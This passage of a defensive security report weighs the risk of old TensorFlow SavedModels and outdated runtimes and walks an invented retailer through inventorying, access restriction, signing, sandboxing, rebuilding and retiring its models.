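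*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) tested the idea that old code is safer because people have had years to find its flaws. For 700 releases of 38 popular programs, it compared the time from release to the first published flaw with the time from that flaw to the next. If people found the easiest flaws immediately, the first interval should be shorter.

Instead, it was longer in 62% of releases, and the median ratio between the two intervals was 1.54. Clark and colleagues call this the "honeymoon effect" and attribute it mainly to the time attackers need to become familiar with new software. They also found that 77% of the first flaws affected earlier versions, so they had gone unnoticed for at least one release.

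If TensorFlow follows this pattern, many flaws found in a new version will also exist in the old versions that companies still run. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that flaws in packages used by language-model projects took a median of 4.7 years to be disclosed. A TensorFlow version from 2022 could easily contain flaws that are still undisclosed.

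The honeymoon study is limited as evidence here because it covers popular programs and measures when flaws became public, not when attackers used them. Its explanation also gives some support to the view that decline makes software safer, since fewer attackers will bother to learn TensorFlow's code if fewer people use it.

Other research suggests that code can become more secure as it ages. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD over seven and a half years and concluded that it became more secure, although 62% of the reported flaws had been there from the beginning. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years with the same result, and found that Firefox had improved too. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, was more sceptical, because the data could not rule out that people keep finding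 flaws in a program at a constant rate.

OpenBSD and Firefox improve because their developers fix them, and users benefit only if they update. A company that has not updated TensorFlow since 2022 gets none of the later fixes. Those fixes may even put it in more danger, because a public fix shows attackers where to look. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes such a case in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software. Days after Microsoft announced a patch, attackers began exploiting a similar flaw that was still unpatched.

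#### How owners react to abandonment

Owners are slow to replace software that has lost its maintainers. Of the 28,100 widely used npm packages that Miller and colleagues studied, 15% became abandoned between 2015 and 2020. Only 18% of the active projects that relied directly on an abandoned package removed it, and those that did took an average of 13.5 months. By comparison, 44% of projects installed a security patch when they needed one.

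A clear notice that a package was no longer maintained made projects 1.58 times as likely to remove it at any given time. TensorFlow users have no such notice, because Google still maintains the current version. They also have less reason to leave than users of an abandoned package. But without a clear end date, some may stay on versions that Google no longer patches.

Neglect can do more damage to the services around a program than to the program itself. Kang, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *When Apps Outlive Vendors*, compared 61,500 abandoned phone apps, mostly for controlling connected devices, with 500 popular apps that still receive updates:

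| | Abandoned apps | Active apps |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with a library that has a known flaw | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| Apps that use outdated encryption | 8.4% | 17% |
| Data destinations that were unreachable, blocklisted or under new ownership | 40.8% | 0.4% |

The abandoned apps' code was not much worse than the active apps', and their encryption was better. The two groups differed most in where they sent their data. The active apps were among the most installed of their kind, so some of this gap may reflect better-funded developers. The equivalent weak points for old SavedModels would be download addresses, publishers' accounts and storage passwords that nobody looks after any more.

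#### Do attackers use old flaws?

Attackers clearly do keep exploiting old flaws. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reports that a flaw published 12 years earlier was the seventh most targeted in 2025. In a Talos discussion of the same data, one speaker linked 40% of the 100 most exploited flaws to devices that their makers no longer supported. GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors internet attacks, found that 40% of the flaws exploited in 2024 were at least four years old.

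These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they leave out the old ones that attackers ignored. Most flaws are never known to be exploited. About 1% of the flaws reported in 2025 (422 out of more than 40,000) had confirmed exploitation, according to BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* (2026).

A server's age may matter less than whether attackers can reach it. Cisco Talos concludes that attackers now choose targets more by how exposed and exploitable they are than by how old the flaw is. An old Triton server that accepts requests from the internet is therefore a much better target than an equally old one on a closed internal network.

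### Where the comparison with old software fails

Research on old software is mostly about flaws that someone has to discover and a developer can fix. A malicious SavedModel does not need a flaw, so it has no honeymoon period and does not become more dangerous with age. Its risk depends much more on scanners, sandboxes and permissions than on patches.

If a company trained a model itself in 2021 and nobody has altered the SavedModel files since, the graph is as safe as it was then. The software that runs it may have become less safe, so studies of neglected software apply much better to old versions of TensorFlow and Triton than to model files.

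Comparing TensorFlow with abandoned packages can also exaggerate its neglect. *MALTA* (2026) points out that software with little activity may be stable or "feature complete". TensorFlow's current version, unlike an abandoned package, still receives maintenance.

Old network devices are also a poor comparison for many model servers. Attackers can search the internet for these devices, but they need access to a company's storage before they can replace a SavedModel.

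### Combining the two arguments

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different things. A smaller user base mainly affects how often attackers try, while neglect mainly affects how often they succeed:

yearly chance of compromise = attempts per server × chance that an attempt succeeds

If attempts per server halve and each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, the yearly chance that a given server is compromised stays the same. In the invented example, total incidents would fall by a fifth, because there are a fifth fewer servers. If attempts per server stay the same and the chance of success doubles, total incidents would rise by 60%. The argument from user numbers is strongest for mass attacks through public hubs, and the argument from neglect is strongest for exposed servers running old software.

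### Which inputs are known for SavedModel?

The available evidence does not give a reliable value for any of the model's five inputs:

| Input | Evidence for SavedModel |
|---|---|
| New downloads | Large counts of hub models and downloads do not separate the format |
| Share that are malicious | Large scans confirmed no malicious graph, but covered few SavedModels |
| Share missed by checks | Two research tools caught the same four attacks, and hub scanners have no published miss rate |
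| Servers | No reliable public count |
| Yearly chance of compromise | Studies of malicious models identify no victims, but were not designed to find them |

The evidence is consistent with a very wide range for the share of models that are malicious. Ali and Case found no malicious models among about 1,160 TensorFlow and Keras models. Even if their scanner caught everything, a true share as high as one in 390 would produce that result 5% of the time.

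That is more than 25 times the one in 10,000 used in the invented example. At one in 390, the 1,000 original downloads would cause about 0.5 incidents a year, as many as the 500 servers. The decline would then raise the total only from about 1.0 to 1.1 incidents a year. The total would fall if the malicious share were above about one in 267, or if the yearly chance of compromise rose to 0.17% instead of 0.2%.

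## What can an organisation that still runs SavedModels do?

An organisation can reduce its risk without knowing how common malicious SavedModels are. Finding every model and limiting who can replace it takes days. Rebuilding a model can take weeks, and makes most sense for models that came from outside the organisation and are still needed.

Suppose a furniture retailer has three SavedModels. The company and all its details are invented.

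| Model | Origin | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns model, which predicts which orders customers will send back | Trained in-house in 2022 | Keep | No stranger supplied the graph, and the company still has the code and data |
| Photo model, which finds furniture similar to a customer's picture | Downloaded from TensorFlow Hub in 2021 | Isolate now, then rebuild | The shop needs it, but cannot be sure what the graph does |
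| Email model, which sorts customers' messages | Unknown, found on a shared drive | Retire | Nobody can vouch for it, and staff can sort messages another way |

The decisions depend on these details. For example, if the returns model needed a custom operation that works only with an old version of TensorFlow, the retailer would have to isolate that model too.

### Finding the models

The retailer starts by searching its servers, laptops, cloud storage and container images for files named saved_model.pb. It finds the photo model on the web shop's server, in an engineer's download cache and in an old container image.

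The organisation also needs to search its code for tfhub.dev addresses and for functions that load SavedModels, such as `hub.load` and `TFSMLayer`, because a program on a newly built machine may have no model on disk until it first runs and downloads one.

Training code needs the same search, because developers often used a TensorFlow Hub model as one layer of their own model, and exporting the result copies the downloaded graph into the new SavedModel. A model trained in-house can therefore contain operations written by outsiders. The retailer finds no TensorFlow Hub address in the code for its returns model, so it can keep treating the graph as its own.

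The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven large economies, published a list of what an inventory of an AI system should contain. It includes each model's producer, version, hash and history, and the software needed to run it. The retailer's entry for the photo model might look like this:

```
name:       photo model
producer:   Google, through TensorFlow Hub
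version:    4, downloaded 2021
hash:       SHA-256, recorded December 2026
runtime:    TensorFlow Serving 2.8
used by:    web shop
owner:      search team
```

The agencies recommend writing "unknown" when a version or hash is unavailable. The retailer can do the same for the email model's producer, so the next person to read the inventory can see that this information is missing.

An inventory can reveal forgotten systems, which are a common cause of trouble. New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC NZ, reports that organisations often don't discover that an old system is still in use until ransomware hits it. An inventory doesn't block attacks by itself, though, and the G7 group warns that companies have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

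### Limiting who can change a model

Anyone who can write to TensorFlow Serving's watched folder can choose what the server runs. The retailer finds that 14 accounts have this permission, including those of two former employees and a training job that nobody uses.

An organisation can restrict write access to the server's model folder to the program that deploys new models. Engineers put a new model in a separate folder, and the program copies it across after a second person approves it. The same restriction has to cover the server's configuration file and the network port that accepts new configurations.

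The server's account should be able to read the model folder but not write to it. Otherwise, a malicious graph could use a file operation to replace the other models on the server.

This restriction blocks the easiest way to replace a model without anyone downloading anything. An intruder who takes over the deployment program or a storage administrator's account can still replace the model. The restriction also doesn't protect against a bad model already in the folder.

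### Recording hashes and signing models

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, is a checksum that is practically impossible to match with a different file. The retailer can record a hash for every file in a model's directory, keep the list on another system and check the files against it before each deployment.

A hash proves that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but not that the file was safe at that time. If an intruder altered the photo model in 2023 and the retailer first records its hash in December 2026, the altered file will pass every later check.

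The retailer can sometimes extend the record backwards. If a backup from 2021 contains the same files and nobody has tampered with the backup, nobody has altered the model since then. The retailer can also compare its copy with the same version on Kaggle. It should use the unpacked files for this, because two archives with identical contents can have different hashes. A match makes later tampering on the retailer's side unlikely, but the publisher's original could still contain a harmful operation.

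#### The OpenSSF specification

The retailer can also sign the models it approves. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program lists every file in the model's directory with its hash, then signs the whole list. This suits SavedModels well, because an intruder can change a model's behaviour by altering its graph, variables or assets. The program stores the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

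With Sigstore, the signing service OpenSSF recommends, the commands look like this:

```
model_signing sign models/returns/7

model_signing verify models/returns/7 \
  --signature <signature file> \
  --identity <expected signer> \
  --identity_provider <login service>
```

The signer proves their identity by logging in and does not need to store a long-term secret key. Companies can also use their own keys or certificates. In either case, the person verifying the model must specify whose signature to expect, since an attacker can produce a valid signature under another name.

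The specification is usable but still developing. Maruseac leads the OpenSSF group responsible for it and used to work on TensorFlow's security. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July podcast, Maruseac said that version 1.1 of the software was out, 1.2 was due soon, and version 2 was waiting for a format that can hold several claims about a model in one file. Sigstore's package listing, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still classes the software as alpha, an early stage of development.

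Some hubs already use model signing. NVIDIA began signing its own models on its hub in March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Maruseac says that Kaggle's library signs a model during upload and Kaggle's servers verify the signature. Signing helps with new downloads, but the retailer's copy from 2021 came without a signature.

Maruseac described automatic checking by frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX as a possible future step. For now, the retailer has to add the check itself, most naturally in the deployment program, just before the program copies a model into the watched folder. The check is of little use if other accounts can still write to that folder, because an intruder could add a model afterwards. It also doesn't stop an intruder who can sign models in the retailer's name.

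### Listing a graph's operations

The retailer can list a model's operations without loading it, by reading saved_model.pb as data:

```
from tensorflow.core.protobuf import saved_model_pb2

model = saved_model_pb2.SavedModel()
with open("saved_model.pb", "rb") as f:
    model.ParseFromString(f.read())

ops = set()
for part in model.meta_graphs:
    ops.update(n.op for n in part.graph_def.node)
    for function in part.graph_def.library.function:
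        ops.update(n.op for n in function.node_def)

print(sorted(ops))
```

Without the inner loop, the script could miss a file operation, because TensorFlow 2 keeps most of a model's operations inside stored functions. It is still safest to run the script in a sandbox, since a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the software that reads it.

Some file operations on the list are normal, because most SavedModels contain `SaveV2` and `RestoreV2`, which write and read the model's own weights. `WriteFile` in a model that compares photographs would be much harder to explain.

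The retailer has a better test for the returns model. It can export the model again from its own code, with the same version of TensorFlow, and compare the lists of operations in the two files. An operation that appears only in the old file needs an explanation.

A clean list rules out only crude attacks, because this check has the same limits as a scanner. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* recommends combining such static checks, as a lightweight way to reject known attacks, with monitoring what a model does when it runs.

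### A sandbox with no way out

The photo model is the best candidate for a sandbox, since the retailer needs it but cannot fully check it. The retailer gives it a separate server process with these limits:

- It can read its own model folder and no other company files.
- It can write only to a small temporary folder, which the system empties at each restart.
- It accepts requests from the web shop but cannot open connections of its own, either to the internet or to other company systems.
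- It runs under an account with no passwords or keys.

On a rented cloud machine, the network rule also has to block the provider's internal address that issues temporary passwords to programs.

The photo model should not share a server process with the returns model. TensorFlow Serving runs all its models' graphs together, and TensorFlow's developers leave isolation to users, so they do not count a missing barrier as a flaw in the software. They also warn that data may leak between models that share a GPU. A small photo model may run well enough on a CPU, which would avoid this risk.

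With these limits, a malicious graph cannot send a stolen file to an attacker or plant a file where another program will run it. It still receives customers' photographs and can give wrong answers. It might also reveal information through those answers, though the sandbox holds little to reveal. An attacker could still use a memory error to escape the sandbox, so the sandboxed runtime needs updates too.

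### Updating the runtime

The retailer's servers run TensorFlow Serving 2.8, from 2022. To update them, the retailer starts a current version beside the old one, sends both a few thousand recorded requests and compares the answers. For the photo model, this test has to run inside the sandbox. If the differences are too small to matter, the retailer switches to the current version.

An update removes known flaws but does not restrict a graph's ordinary file operations.

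A company that keeps an old version of Triton for its SavedModels could move them to TensorFlow Serving, which Google still maintains. The models could stay as they are, but the programs that call them would probably need changes because the two servers have different interfaces.

Some models will not run on a newer version of TensorFlow. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) advises owners who cannot upgrade unsupported products to disconnect them from the internet and other networks where possible, and to keep important data off them. A prediction server needs some network connection, but often only to a single program.

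### Rebuilding from trusted code and data

Rebuilding is the only measure that removes a suspect graph while keeping the service it provides. The retailer cannot repeat the photo model's original training because it does not have the publisher's data, but it can choose a newer image model with safetensors weights and take the model code from an established library.

Downloading the new model is easier than switching to it. The old model turned each of the shop's 40,000 product pictures into a list of numbers, and the web shop finds similar furniture by comparing those lists. Lists from two different models are not comparable, so the retailer has to process every picture again before it can switch. It also has to test the new model on its own photographs, even if the publisher reports good results.

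Retraining the returns model now, by contrast, would remove little risk, because its graph came from the retailer's own code. The retailer can wait for the next scheduled retraining. If it exports the retrained model as a SavedModel again, the new file will need the same protection as the old one.

Trusted code does not guarantee a trustworthy model, because an attacker may have tampered with the training data. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European body ETSI, notes that developers usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It requires developers to document where public training data came from, so that they can later tell whether a reported attack affected their model.

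### Retiring the email model

Deleting the email model immediately could break something that nobody remembers. NCSC's *Decommissioning assets*, guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in May 2025, recommends finding everything connected to an asset first, and having a working replacement before doing anything irreversible. The retailer could proceed like this:

1. It searches its code and file-access logs for programs that use the folder.
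2. It copies the folder to offline storage without loading the model, and records the hashes.
3. It makes the original folder unreadable for a month, long enough for any monthly job to fail. A customer-service script stops working on the second day.
4. It replaces the script with a few simple rules based on words such as "refund" and "delivery".
5. Once the rules work, it deletes the remaining copies, including those on test servers and in caches, and updates the inventory.

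NCSC also recommends a tested plan for going back if something goes wrong. The retailer's plan should be for staff to sort the messages by hand, because restoring the old model would bring back the risk. If the retailer could not do without the old model during the change, it could run it briefly in the same kind of sandbox as the photo model.

Retiring the model ends the risk of future harm from the file but does not undo any harm already done, so the retailer should list the model's operations before deleting the last copy. If it finds an operation it cannot explain, it should treat this as a possible break-in and change any passwords that the script's account could read.

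### What the official guidance requires

Most of the official guidance from 2025 and 2026 is voluntary for a company like this one. The main new law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for digital products sold in the EU. It does not cover software that a company makes only for its own use, according to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). It also usually excludes software that customers use remotely, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), its summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance. The retailer's three models therefore probably fall outside the Act, though other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

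The answer changes if the retailer sells other shops a program to install that contains the photo model. It then becomes a manufacturer, with these duties:

- **Since 11 September 2026**, it has had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. This includes products it sold earlier.
- **From 11 December 2027**, it must check that outside components do not weaken its product, and must deal with flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Products already on the market before that date are exempt unless the company substantially modifies them.

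The second duty could make an old version of TensorFlow expensive to keep. If a component has a flaw and its developers offer no fix, the manufacturer has to deal with it another way. The Commission's examples include disabling the affected function, writing a patch and replacing the component. Google does not take on this duty by providing TensorFlow for free.

ETSI's standard covers companies that run models as well as those that develop them. It is not a law, but a customer or regulator could ask a company to follow it. It requires an inventory and controls on access to models. A company that uses a poorly documented model must also justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and have controls to reduce it. The retailer would struggle to write a convincing justification for the email model, since a few rules can do the same job.

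The G7 inventory list is explicitly voluntary. In July, CISA and agencies from several other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026), which updates the recommended contents of an inventory for software in general. The additions include a hash for each component and the method used to compute it, according to ASD's ACSC (2026).

British companies certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security scheme, have a firmer obligation to run supported software. The scheme requires it, as NCSC's chief technical officer pointed out in a quote in ITPro's *The NCSC just urged enterprises to ditch Windows 10*. An abandoned server release could therefore put a company's certificate at risk, even if the SavedModel on it is harmless.

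### What to do first

The measures below are ordered by a judgement of how much risk each removes for the work it takes. The figures for working days are rough guesses for the invented retailer.

| Order | Measure | Working days | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make the inventory | 3 | None directly, but the other measures depend on it |
| 2 | Restrict write access | 2 | Large, for all three models |
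| 3 | Retire the email model | 3, plus a month's wait | Large |
| 4 | Sandbox the photo model | 4 | Large |
| 5 | Update the runtime | 5 | Large if attackers can reach the server, otherwise moderate |
| 6 | Record hashes and check signatures | 3 | Moderate |
| 7 | List the graphs' operations | 1 | Small |
| 8 | Replace the photo model | 30 | Moderate, once the old one is in a sandbox |
| 9 | Retrain the returns model early | 15 | Small |

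The first six measures take about 20 days of work, less than replacing the photo model alone. Listing a model's operations takes little work and can be done at any point, though the retailer has to do it for the email model before deleting that model. This measure is low in the table because a clean result should not change any of the decisions.

A company with an old server that accepts requests from the internet should first update it or cut off outside access, and do so the same day. If the company trained all its models itself and uses no downloaded parts, it can put less effort into sandboxes and more into controlling write access and installing updates.
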